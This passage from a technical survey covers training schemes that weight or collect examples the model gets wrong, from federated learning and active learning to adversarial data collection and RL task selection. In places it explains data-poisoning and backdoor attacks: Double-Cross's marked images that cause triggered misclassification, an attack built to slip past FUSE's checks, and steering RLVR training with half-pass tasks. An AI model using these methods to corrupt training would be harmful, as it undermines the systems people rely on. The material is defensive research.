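Sun and colleagues simulated 100 honest clients with different mixes of classes. In each round, they drew ten of these clients and added four attackers. They gave the server 20 trusted examples per class, set q to 1, and gave FUSE the number of attackers.

Only two of the seven attacks tested inflate scale. One sends very large random noise. The other, Magnitude Scaling, copies the message of the honest client with the highest loss and multiplies it by five, which is what that client would have sent if it had reported five times its loss. This is the closest of the seven to pure loss inflation. The table shows its effect on accuracy. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and AGNews contains news articles to sort by topic.

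| Data set | q-fair training, no attack | q-fair training, inflated loss | FUSE, inflated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 43.5% | 81.1% |
| MNIST | 94.9% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| EMNIST | 63.8% | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| AGNews | 81.5% | 76.4% | 82.3% |

The damage to undefended training varied a lot. The averages exclude runs that collapsed (one in five on CIFAR-10 and two in five on MNIST), so they understate the harm on those datasets. On EMNIST, the attack did no harm on average. Inflating the loss gives a contributor influence, but the harm depends on how they use it. The attacker had copied a real client's update, and giving that client extra weight does not necessarily make the model worse.

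The other five attacks work mainly through direction. Three of them (ALIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum) send combinations that don't match any plausible mix of classes. On MNIST the tests caught about 95% of the ALIE messages and nearly all of the Min-Max and Min-Sum messages. The remaining two attacks reverse the average honest update, and one also triples its length. FUSE caught only about 59% of these messages and wrongly rejected about 16% of honest ones, probably because the class updates nearly cancel out late in training, so the reverse of one mixture can resemble another.

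Sun and colleagues mainly measure accuracy under whichever attack does the most harm in each run. On CIFAR-10, FUSE reached 73.9%, while the best alternative, FLTrust, reached 43.8%. FLTrust weights updates by their agreement with an update computed from trusted data. FUSE also did best on the other three data sets, by 4 to 17 points. Part of its advantage comes from the trusted examples, which several of the competing methods don't use.

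A defence could also score well by rejecting every client with a high loss, so Sun and colleagues counted how often FUSE rejected the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses. They compared FUSE with H-nobs, which discards the largest messages.

| Data set | H-nobs, first 300 rounds | FUSE, first 300 rounds | FUSE, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| MNIST | 35.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
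| EMNIST | 24.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AGNews | 22.2% | 9.7% | 11.2% |

The last column comes from a single run per data set. Its values are higher than those in the column before it because honest losses are still close together early in training. The averages also don't show a failure on AGNews, where one attack led FUSE to reject 68% of these clients and none of the attackers in the first 300 rounds.

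FUSE's low rejection rates depend on knowing the number of attackers. When it was set for four attackers but there were none, FUSE rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and EMNIST and fell by less than three points on CIFAR-10, but the clients with the highest losses kept only 53% to 79% of their weight. A threshold that adapts to the messages rejected far fewer honest clients but also let more attackers through.

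Sun and colleagues also designed an attack against FUSE itself, in which the attackers send valid mixtures of a plausible size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy between rounds 200 and 299 was 20.9%, compared with 54.1% without an attack. By the end of training it had recovered to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% without an attack.

Attackers can pass both tests and still hold most of the weight. Suppose the ten honest messages are the same size, and the four attackers send perfect mixtures just under 2.5 times as large. The scale test rejects nobody, so the mixture test rejects four clients, all of them honest, because real data never fit a mixture perfectly. The attackers then hold about 10 of the remaining 16 units of weight, or 63%. They would have held 29% if all 14 messages had counted equally.

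Another weakness is that, on the three image data sets, FUSE tests only the part of the network that does the final classification, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,130 of about 11 million parameters. An attack confined to the other parameters made training collapse on all three data sets, and testing every parameter didn't prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10.

### When a low loss earns more weight

A server can keep clients from gaining influence through high reported losses by giving more weight to clients that report low ones. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FedLAW. "Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything. The server proposes an updated model, and each client reports its loss and gradient on it. A client's score goes up if its gradient agrees with the weighted average and goes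 down as its reported loss rises. The server keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring clients and caps the weight of each.

A malicious client now has a reason to report a loss that is too low, but the limits restrict what it can gain. With ten clients, of which up to three may be malicious, the server can keep seven and cap each at a seventh of the weight. Lying can then raise a client's share from 10% to at most about 14%, and a false loss may not achieve even that if the client's gradient disagrees with the others. Parsa and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training still ends up near the best solution even if attackers report any loss and gradient they like.

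FedLAW has the opposite effect on fairness from q-fair weighting. An honest client with unusual data has a high loss, so its score falls and the server may drop it. The server would then be less likely to learn from that client's data, and the client's loss would stay high.

Clients can misreport more than their loss. Standard federated averaging weights each client by the number of training examples it reports, which the server can't verify. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls exploiting this a weight attack. If nine clients have 1,000 examples each and a tenth falsely claims 9,000, the tenth gets half the weight. Any self-reported number that affects a client's weight creates the same problem.

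### Examples chosen because the model is unsure

When the trainer holds the data, contributors can't misreport a loss, but they can influence which examples the trainer selects. In active learning, the trainer has a large pool of unlabelled examples and pays people to label the ones the model is least sure about. The trainer can't measure the model's error on an example before it is labelled, so it uses the model's uncertainty instead.

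Suppose the pool has 100,000 pictures and the trainer can afford to label 1,000. A contributor who supplied 1,000 pictures, or 1% of the pool, could take up the whole labelling budget if the model is less sure about those than about any others. This works even if the annotators label every picture correctly, because the contributor has still decided what the model learns about.

*Double-Cross Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker can also influence the labels. The attacker altered pictures so that the model would select them and human annotators would then mislabel them. The altered pictures carried a mark, and after retraining, the model misclassified other pictures with the same mark. The attack worked on several image classifiers, and a test on a commercial labelling platform showed that it could fool real annotators.

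Choosing half of the examples at random would limit the contributor in the example above to about half of the labels. A limit on the number of labels per contributor would be stricter, but only if one person can't pose as several contributors. Neither measure detects a misleading picture once it has been selected, so the trainer would also need a second annotator to check suspicious labels.

Spam filters face a similar problem. When a user moves a message out of the spam folder, the filter records an error, and a filter that learns from these corrections will give them a lot of weight. Suppose a filter misfiles 1,000 messages a day and honest users correct all of them. If spammers control 50 accounts and each falsely marks 20 spam messages a day as legitimate, half of all corrections are false. If the filter improves until it misfiles only 100 messages a day, the same false reports make up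 91% of the corrections.

Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that they had made at least four large attempts within a few months.

Attackers don't always need false labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, even though all of those messages were correctly labelled as spam. They also tested a defence that measures how each new message changes the filter's accuracy and rejects the harmful ones, much like the learned weights from trusted data described earlier. It caught these attack messages but failed against an attack meant to block one particular future email, because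 that attack had little effect on the messages used for the check.

### Rules that reward honest reports

A trainer can look for a weighting rule under which contributors do best by being honest, instead of trying to detect dishonest ones. Most of the theory concerns forecasters. In each round, every forecaster reports a probability for some event, such as a team winning a game. The learner combines the reports using its current weights, sees what happens, and updates the weights. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) introduced a version in which the forecasters care about their own credibility and may misreport to increase it.

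The first requirement is a proper loss, which a forecaster expects to minimize by reporting honestly. Squared error is proper, but absolute error isn't, because someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance minimizes their expected absolute error by reporting 100%. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that when selfish forecasters are scored by absolute error, no algorithm can guarantee that its average excess loss over the best forecaster shrinks to zero.

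*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that a proper loss isn't enough to ensure honest reports if forecasters care about their share of the total weight. The usual multiplicative rule multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the forecaster's loss and η is a step size, and then divides by the sum of all the weights. That sum depends on the other forecasters' losses, so one of the two outcomes can matter more to a forecaster.

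Suppose 100 forecasters have equal weights. One believes an event has a 50% chance, and the other 99 report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the first forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. She therefore gains by reporting more than 50%, which reduces her error if the event happens but increases it if it doesn't. With η at 0.5, her best report is about 66%, which raises her expected share of the weight by 1.5% in relative terms. With η at 0.13, a suitable value for 267 rounds, her best report is 53%.

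So the reward for lying shrinks as the steps get smaller. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a similar result for another standard algorithm. Over T rounds, forecasters never gain from reports that differ from their true beliefs by more than the order of 1/√T.

Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive altogether by borrowing from betting schemes. Each forecaster stakes a fraction η of their weight, wins some if their loss is below the weighted average and loses some if it is above. If π_i is forecaster i's weight and ℓ_i their loss, the new weight is

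π_i · (1 − η(ℓ_i − Σ_j π_j ℓ_j)).

The new weights already add up to 1, so they don't need to be divided by their sum. A forecaster's new weight therefore falls linearly with their own loss, whatever the others report. This means a forecaster maximizes their expected weight by minimizing their expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting honestly.

Keeping forecasters honest reduces accuracy only slightly here. The standard measure is regret, the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single forecaster. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for K forecasters and T rounds, the regret is at most 2√(T ln K). The proof uses the best forecaster's weight, which starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1. If the learner kept doing much worse than that forecaster, the weight would grow past 1, so the regret can't be more than (ln K)/η + ηT. Choosing η = √(ln K / T) gives the bound.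 With 100 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 429, or 0.043 per round on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

The guarantee is weaker if the learner can see only one forecaster's report each round. The regret bound for Freeman and colleagues' algorithm then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) states that this algorithm can't do better in the worst case.

Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts of American football games from a public competition. With full information, the rule designed to encourage honesty had almost the same regret as the multiplicative one, though a third algorithm, Hedge, did better than both. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much the rule reduces accuracy, not whether it makes people more honest.

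The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their weight in the next round. Those who plan further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains were negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues examined. Freeman and colleagues also give an algorithm under which even these forecasters have no incentive to misreport, but they could not prove that its regret stays low. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies this case.

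These results are harder to apply to people who supply training data. A forecaster can't choose who wins the game, so the learner can check forecasts against an independent outcome. But a data contributor often supplies both the input and the label, and so helps decide what counts as an error.

The rule also rewards low error, and reversing it to reward high error removes the incentive to report honestly. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a squared error of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.70 from reporting 0%. If higher error earned more weight, 0% would be the best report.

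A trainer could get closer to the forecasting setting by scoring contributors on how much their data improve the model's predictions of outcomes that the trainer observes independently. Contributors would then gain weight by supplying hard but useful examples, not by only raising the error. Freeman and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this scheme, because the value of one contributor's data depends on what the others supply and on what the model has already learned.

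## Collecting new examples that the current model gets wrong

Reweighting can't correct a weakness that none of the trainer's examples reveals. Some trainers therefore search for new inputs that the current model gets wrong, label them, add them to the training data, retrain, and repeat the search on the retrained model. A program can do the search, or the trainer can pay people to do it. Paying them for failures gives them a reason to raise the measured error.

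### Small changes and free writing

In adversarial training, as researchers use it for image classifiers, a program alters the inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, y is its recorded label, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as shifting every pixel by at most a tiny amount. The inner step finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step trains the model on the changed input. The adversary chooses the inputs here, rather than the example weights as in DRO.

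Suppose a classifier predicts +1 when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The input (1, 1), labelled +1, has a score of 1. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.4 changes the input to (0.6, 1.4), and the score falls to −0.2. A classifier that used only x₁ would still score 0.6 in the worst case, so adversarial training would favour it on this input.

Nobody has to relabel the altered inputs, because the changes are meant to be too small to affect the right answer. But the search only covers inputs close to the ones the trainer already has, and if the original label is wrong, every altered copy gets the same wrong label. People who write examples from scratch can produce kinds that the training data lack, but someone then has to decide the right answer for each one and may get it wrong.

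### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this loop with paid writers in *Adversarial NLI*. The task, as in MultiNLI, was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a short text and a target label, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds.

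When the model got a statement wrong, two other people checked the writer's label, and a third broke any tie. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the data collected so far and began the next round. The first model was BERT, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models, which are more powerful. The table shows how often the model disagreed with the writer and how often the checkers confirmed the writer's label.

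| Round | Claimed failures | Confirmed failures | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

The share of claims that were confirmed fell after the first round, as the enrichment formula predicts for a better model. An unconfirmed claim doesn't always mean a wrong label, since some statements are ambiguous. The third round used more varied texts, which may be why its failure rate didn't fall. On Wikipedia texts alone, the confirmed failure rate dropped to 6.9%.

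A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data got 24.2% of the second round's test examples right and 22.4% of the third's, below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding the training data from all three rounds raised these figures to 48.9% and 44.4%. Accuracy on two ordinary NLI collections stayed at around 91% and 93%. The training set still included the ordinary data, which outnumbered the new examples by more than five to one.

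Some of the failures were specific to the type of model the writers were trying to fool. When RoBERTa and XLNet were trained on the same data, RoBERTa scored six points higher on the first round's test set, which writers had aimed at BERT. XLNet scored two and four points higher on the two sets aimed at RoBERTa.

### Whether the gains carry over to ordinary data

Adversarial NLI had no comparison group of writers working without a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that would fool BERT, another tried to fool a different model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups drew on the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and marked the answer to each question in the passage. The study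 collected over 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

For the BERT group, the researchers built three training sets with the same number of questions from each passage, 11,330 in total. One had only questions that had fooled BERT, one had a random sample of the questions written by workers trying to fool it, and one had ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from a RoBERTa model trained on each set.

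| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BiDAF, an older model | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

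Training on adversarial questions helped on the first three sets, which other researchers had also collected adversarially, and hurt on the other four. When the researchers used BERT instead, models trained on ordinary questions scored significantly higher than those trained on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets, and more than ten points higher on six of them.

On the four ordinary sets, training on the random sample gave better results than training on the questions that had fooled BERT, even though the same group of workers wrote both. Discarding the questions that the model could answer therefore made the training data worse for ordinary use. The workers had also changed what they asked about. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among the same number of ordinary questions. BERT may have been good at dates, which would have given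 workers little reason to ask about them.

Such a shift can raise accuracy on adversarial tests while lowering it elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the questions in ordinary use ask for names or dates and the other 10% are numerical. If a model fails 5% of the name and date questions and 50% of the numerical ones, numerical questions make up just over half of its failures. Suppose training on those failures cuts the error rate on numerical questions to 30% but raises it on name and date questions to 8%. The error rate on an even mix of the two then falls from 27.5% to 19%, while the error rate in ordinary use rises from 9.5% to 10.2%.

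Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for a two-label version of NLI, using only ten paragraphs to keep the task small. In each round, separate groups of workers each wrote 550 statements with no model, with a fixed model, or with a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote the test set, about 1,000 statements on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool a model.

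For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on statements aimed at the updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements were more varied and grammatically more complex, and they contained fewer of the word patterns that let a model predict the label without using the paragraph. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value than a larger number of ordinary ones.

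The advantage didn't extend to two outside NLI test sets, where all three final models performed about as well as the model trained without any of the new data. More rounds can therefore help on ordinary questions about familiar material, but neither this study nor Kaushik's gives much reason to expect better results on unfamiliar material.

### Why progress can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines how much the loop can improve a model if everyone does their job well. Each round of its basic model has three steps.

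1. The trainer fits a model whose error rate on the current training data is at most ε.
2. Annotators find the inputs that this model gets wrong in the real distribution, and supply a representative sample of them.
3. The next training set mixes the original data and the failures of every model so far in equal parts.

The final classifier is a majority vote of all the models. If ε were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one model would be wrong on any input, and a majority vote of three models would always be right.

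Three rounds still help when ε is above zero. Suppose the original data match the real distribution. The first model fails on at most ε of the inputs. Its failures make up half of the second training set, so the second model gets at most a fraction 2ε of them wrong, and the two models fail together on at most 2ε² of all inputs. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². This bound is 2.75% when ε is 5% and 0.11% when ε is 1%.

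More rounds can't guarantee much more than this. Shirali and colleagues construct a run in which the vote's error never drops below ε²/8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the trainer weights the data and the votes. With ε at 5%, every model in the run gets 1.25% of inputs wrong. All the models make the same mistakes on 0.03% of inputs, and the rest of each model's mistakes are new. The next model can repeat all the shared mistakes and still stay under its 5% limit, because they make up only 2.5% of each collection of failures.

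After 40 rounds, the models in this run can repeat old mistakes instead of making new ones. By then the training data contain so many collections of failures that at least one has a weight of 2.5% or less, and a model can get that entire collection wrong again without exceeding its error limit. Shirali and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier.

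AdaBoost avoids the error floor because an example that every classifier gets wrong keeps gaining weight until some classifier has to get it right. Doing the same with annotators would require reweighting the whole distribution, including inputs that nobody has collected, which Shirali and colleagues consider impractical.

The theorem shows only that a bad run is possible. To see whether such runs occur in practice, the researchers simulated the loop on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, an NLI data set. They used only examples that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect solution existed. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs in which the models' early shared mistakes resembled the theoretical bad case tended to end with higher error (a correlation of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI). The simulations used small networks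 and no annotators.

The accuracy gains that Wallace and colleagues found over many rounds don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case and a vote of separate models. They trained a single model on all the data and stopped at round 20 because accuracy on held-out examples had begun to level off.

### Label noise and nested loops

The theory so far assumes that every input has a correct label that some model could learn. Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where a fraction δ of inputs have random labels. With two classes, any model is wrong on half of those inputs, so they add δ/2 to its error rate, while learnable inputs add at most ε. If δ is 10% and ε is 1%, at least 83% of the first model's errors are on inputs with random labels.

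The next training set is half original data and half failures, so at least 47% of it has random labels, up from 10%. According to the theorem, when δ is larger than ε, a substantial share of the training data stays unlearnable for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε, so the problem lasts longer when the model builders are better at their job.

Shirali and colleagues then try to get below the floor in the noise-free case with a hierarchical design. It runs the three-round loop and treats the resulting vote as a single model. Annotators collect that model's failures, and the trainer starts another three-round loop on the new mixture. After a third loop, the final classifier is a vote among the three resulting models. Its error is of order ε³, which is better than ε² when ε is small, but not the ε⁴ that squaring the error twice would give.

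The design needs nine models in sequence instead of three, and a further layer would need 27. The loops can't run in parallel, because annotators working separately might find the same failures. The proof's bound is 543ε³. When ε is 1%, this is 0.05%, about half the bound for three rounds. When ε is 5%, it is 6.8%, which is worse than the 2.75% for three rounds. The extra rounds give a better guarantee only if ε is below about 2%.

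### Searching for rare failures

Trainers also use the loop to remove rare but serious failures, even if average accuracy hardly changes. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this idea. A language model continued short stories, and a separate classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

After training the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, the researchers attacked and retrained it three times. They first used examples contractors wrote by hand, then automatic paraphrases of those, and finally examples contractors wrote with an editing tool. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every version on the same number of excerpts.

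Contractors' average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On 100,033 ordinary excerpts, the original classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, and the retrained versions missed two or three. All versions blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts, but this had little effect on story quality because the generator could produce another sentence.

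Those two or three misses are too few to show whether retraining made the classifier safer in ordinary use. The search times are more informative, but they depend on who is searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous cases, particularly against the retrained classifiers. The researchers used different strategies in their own searches and found more blatant injuries that the classifier had missed.

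### What a payment per failure rewards

A writer who gets a bonus whenever the model is marked wrong can earn it by finding a real weakness, writing an ambiguous question or labeling a wrong answer as correct. In Kaushik's study, workers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one the model got wrong, so their pay doubled if it got all five wrong. Suppose the model is marked wrong on 20% of honest questions and 95% of questions with false answers. The average bonus is then 3 cents for an honest question and about 14 cents for one with a false answer.

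Paying the bonus only after other people have confirmed the label, as both Nie's and Wallace's studies did, reduces this incentive. In the example, if the checkers accept all honest questions, they must reject at least 79% of the false ones to make cheating unprofitable. The checks must become stricter as the model improves. If honest questions fool it only 5% of the time, the checkers must reject about 95% of the false ones.

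Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong. A writer with one bad question in ten would usually pass this check. In Wallace's study, at least three people labelled every statement without seeing the writer's answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed.

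The table compares this rule with Nie's, which required two of up to three checkers to agree with the writer. It shows the chance that the writer's label passes if there are two possible labels and the checkers answer independently.

| Share of people who agree with the writer | Nie's rule | Wallace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 30% | 22% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

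Both rules stop most plain falsehoods, but an ambiguous statement passes half the time under Nie's rule. A writer who can't find a real weakness therefore does better by submitting an ambiguous statement than by giving a false label. Wallace's rule is much harder to exploit this way, but it also rejects more statements that are sound.

Wallace and colleagues discarded 30% of the ordinary statements, 35% of those aimed at the fixed model and 37% of those aimed at the updated one. This suggests that trying to fool a model produces more unclear or wrongly labelled statements, but the difference is modest when the bonus depends on the check. Ziegler's contractors were supposed to submit only excerpts they believed contained an injury, but labellers confirmed one in 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of those written with the tool. Labellers could also answer "unsure", so the rest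 weren't all clear mistakes.

Some errors remain after checking. An expert reviewed 500 confirmed examples from each round of Adversarial NLI and flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Individual workers disagreed with the experts' labels on about 7% of the statements in Wallace's test set, even after the researchers removed the most disputed ones. Adding more checkers helps less if they all misread a statement in the same way.

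Trainers also save money by leaving training examples unchecked, as Nie and colleagues did with many of theirs. They found that confirmed failures were much more useful than unconfirmed ones in training sets of equal size. For the later rounds, a model trained only on unconfirmed failures did no better than chance.

Even perfect checking wouldn't stop writers from concentrating on whatever fools the model fastest. Nie and colleagues made this harder by picking a model at random from a group for each attempt, so writers couldn't rely on one model's quirks. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would keep the topics closer to those of ordinary questions.

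## Choosing reinforcement-learning tasks by pass rate

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error rather than by copying recorded answers. It takes actions, such as moves in a video game or words in a solution, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the model's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Because the policy also determines which situations the model encounters, the training data change as the model learns. The first error-driven methods in this field chose which past experiences to reuse, while later ones choose which tasks the model attempts next.

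### Prioritised replay

Many game-playing agents store their experience as transitions. A transition records a situation, the action the agent took, the reward, and the situation that followed. These agents also keep a value estimate V, which predicts the total future reward from each situation. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far off that prediction was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If the agent predicted 2, received a reward of 1 and now predicts 3, and γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7.

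Earlier agents sampled stored transitions uniformly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul et al., 2015) samples transition i with probability p_i^α / Σ p_k^α, where p_i is the size of its TD error plus a small constant. With α = 0.6, a transition with four times the error is sampled about 2.3 times as often. A second version sets p_i to 1/rank, with transitions ranked from largest error to smallest, so that a single huge error can't dominate the sampling.

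The method corrects for uneven sampling by multiplying each update by (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions and P(i) is the sampling probability, and then rescaling the multipliers so that the largest is 1. At β = 1 the correction is complete. At β = 0.4, a transition drawn ten times as often as another still has about four times the influence. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing.

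DQN, an Atari-playing agent, did better with prioritised replay than with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. But the method recomputes a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so one with a low error on the first visit may never be replayed. Random rewards cause a different problem. If a move ends the game with a reward of 0 or 2, decided by a coin toss, the best possible prediction is 1, and the TD error then has size 1 every time, however long the agent trains. A move with a fixed reward has zero error once fully learned, so the agent keeps replaying the coin toss.

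The effect is stronger in agents rewarded for their own prediction errors, a reward meant to make them explore. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that if the environment is random, even a perfect predictor keeps earning this reward, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent stays in front of a television showing static. One method ignores anything the agent can't affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which this method failed once the agent had a remote control.

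The earliest remedy was to reward a fall in the error over time instead of the error itself. The error on static never falls, so static earns no reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) removes the randomness from the prediction task. The agent predicts the output of a fixed network with random parameters, which is always the same for the same situation, so the error is high mainly in unfamiliar situations.

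### Replaying whole levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) prioritized future tasks instead of stored transitions. Its agents play games in which a program generates the levels, such as maze layouts. After each attempt, the method scores the level by the average size of the agent's value errors, and the agent is more likely to replay levels with high scores.

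This score favours levels that the agent completes on some attempts and fails on others, because the error in its value estimate is large there. If the agent always fails or always completes a level, the estimate comes to predict that result and the error is small. Jiang and colleagues take a large error as a sign that the level is at the edge of the agent's ability, but a level decided by luck would also produce one.

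The method did significantly better than uniform sampling on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in a standard collection. Combined with the best earlier method, it raised test scores by over 76% compared with standard training.

### Groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is a language model, each task is a question or problem, and a checker decides whether an attempt passes. A common family of algorithms has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, describe this as a way to do without a separate value estimate, since the average of the group takes its place. The best-known algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

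score = (reward − average) / standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight solutions it generated.

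The chance that a group of G attempts is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, depends on the pass rate p, the chance that one attempt passes. All G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The reward is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and both have mean p. The variance of the reward is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p).

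| Pass rate | Reward variance | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | nearly 100% |

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the pass rate also limits the size of the average update. If p is the pass rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)), passing attempts make up a share p of all attempts and each scores (1 − p)/σ, so their combined weight is σ. Failing attempts make up a share 1 − p and each scores −p/σ, so their combined weight is −σ. The average update is therefore σ times the difference between the average gradient of passing attempts and that of failing ones. At a pass rate of 5%, σ is 0.22, less than half its maximum of 0.5. The difference between the gradients also varies by task, so Mahrooghi and colleagues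 present this as an intuition and not a complete theory.

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the examples the model fails most. Under group-relative scoring, however, a task the model always fails contributes no learning signal, so selection methods for RLVR favour tasks of intermediate difficulty over the hardest ones.

A model may have nothing useful to learn from a task with a middling pass rate. If it guesses on a true-or-false question, it passes half the time, so the question gets the highest possible priority, like the coin toss in prioritised replay. A faulty checker that accepted answers at random would keep a task at that priority permanently. Someone who wanted to influence this kind of training would therefore supply tasks that the model passes about half the time, since tasks it always fails get no weight.

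### Sampling and discarding

The simplest selection method is to generate the attempts first, then drop the groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, does this and keeps sampling new tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. It doesn't need to estimate pass rates in advance, but it spends compute on every group it throws away. If a quarter of the groups are mixed, the model generates four groups for each one it trains on.

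*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this extra computation on three language models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on randomly chosen tasks took 296,000 attempts for each model, while sampling and discarding took between 1.0 and 2.3 million. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, with training time in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
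|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 29.1% (11 h) | 47.9% (17 h) | 44.1% (12 h) |
| Sampling and discarding | 30.7% (25 h) | 50.8% (48 h) | 55.4% (37 h) |
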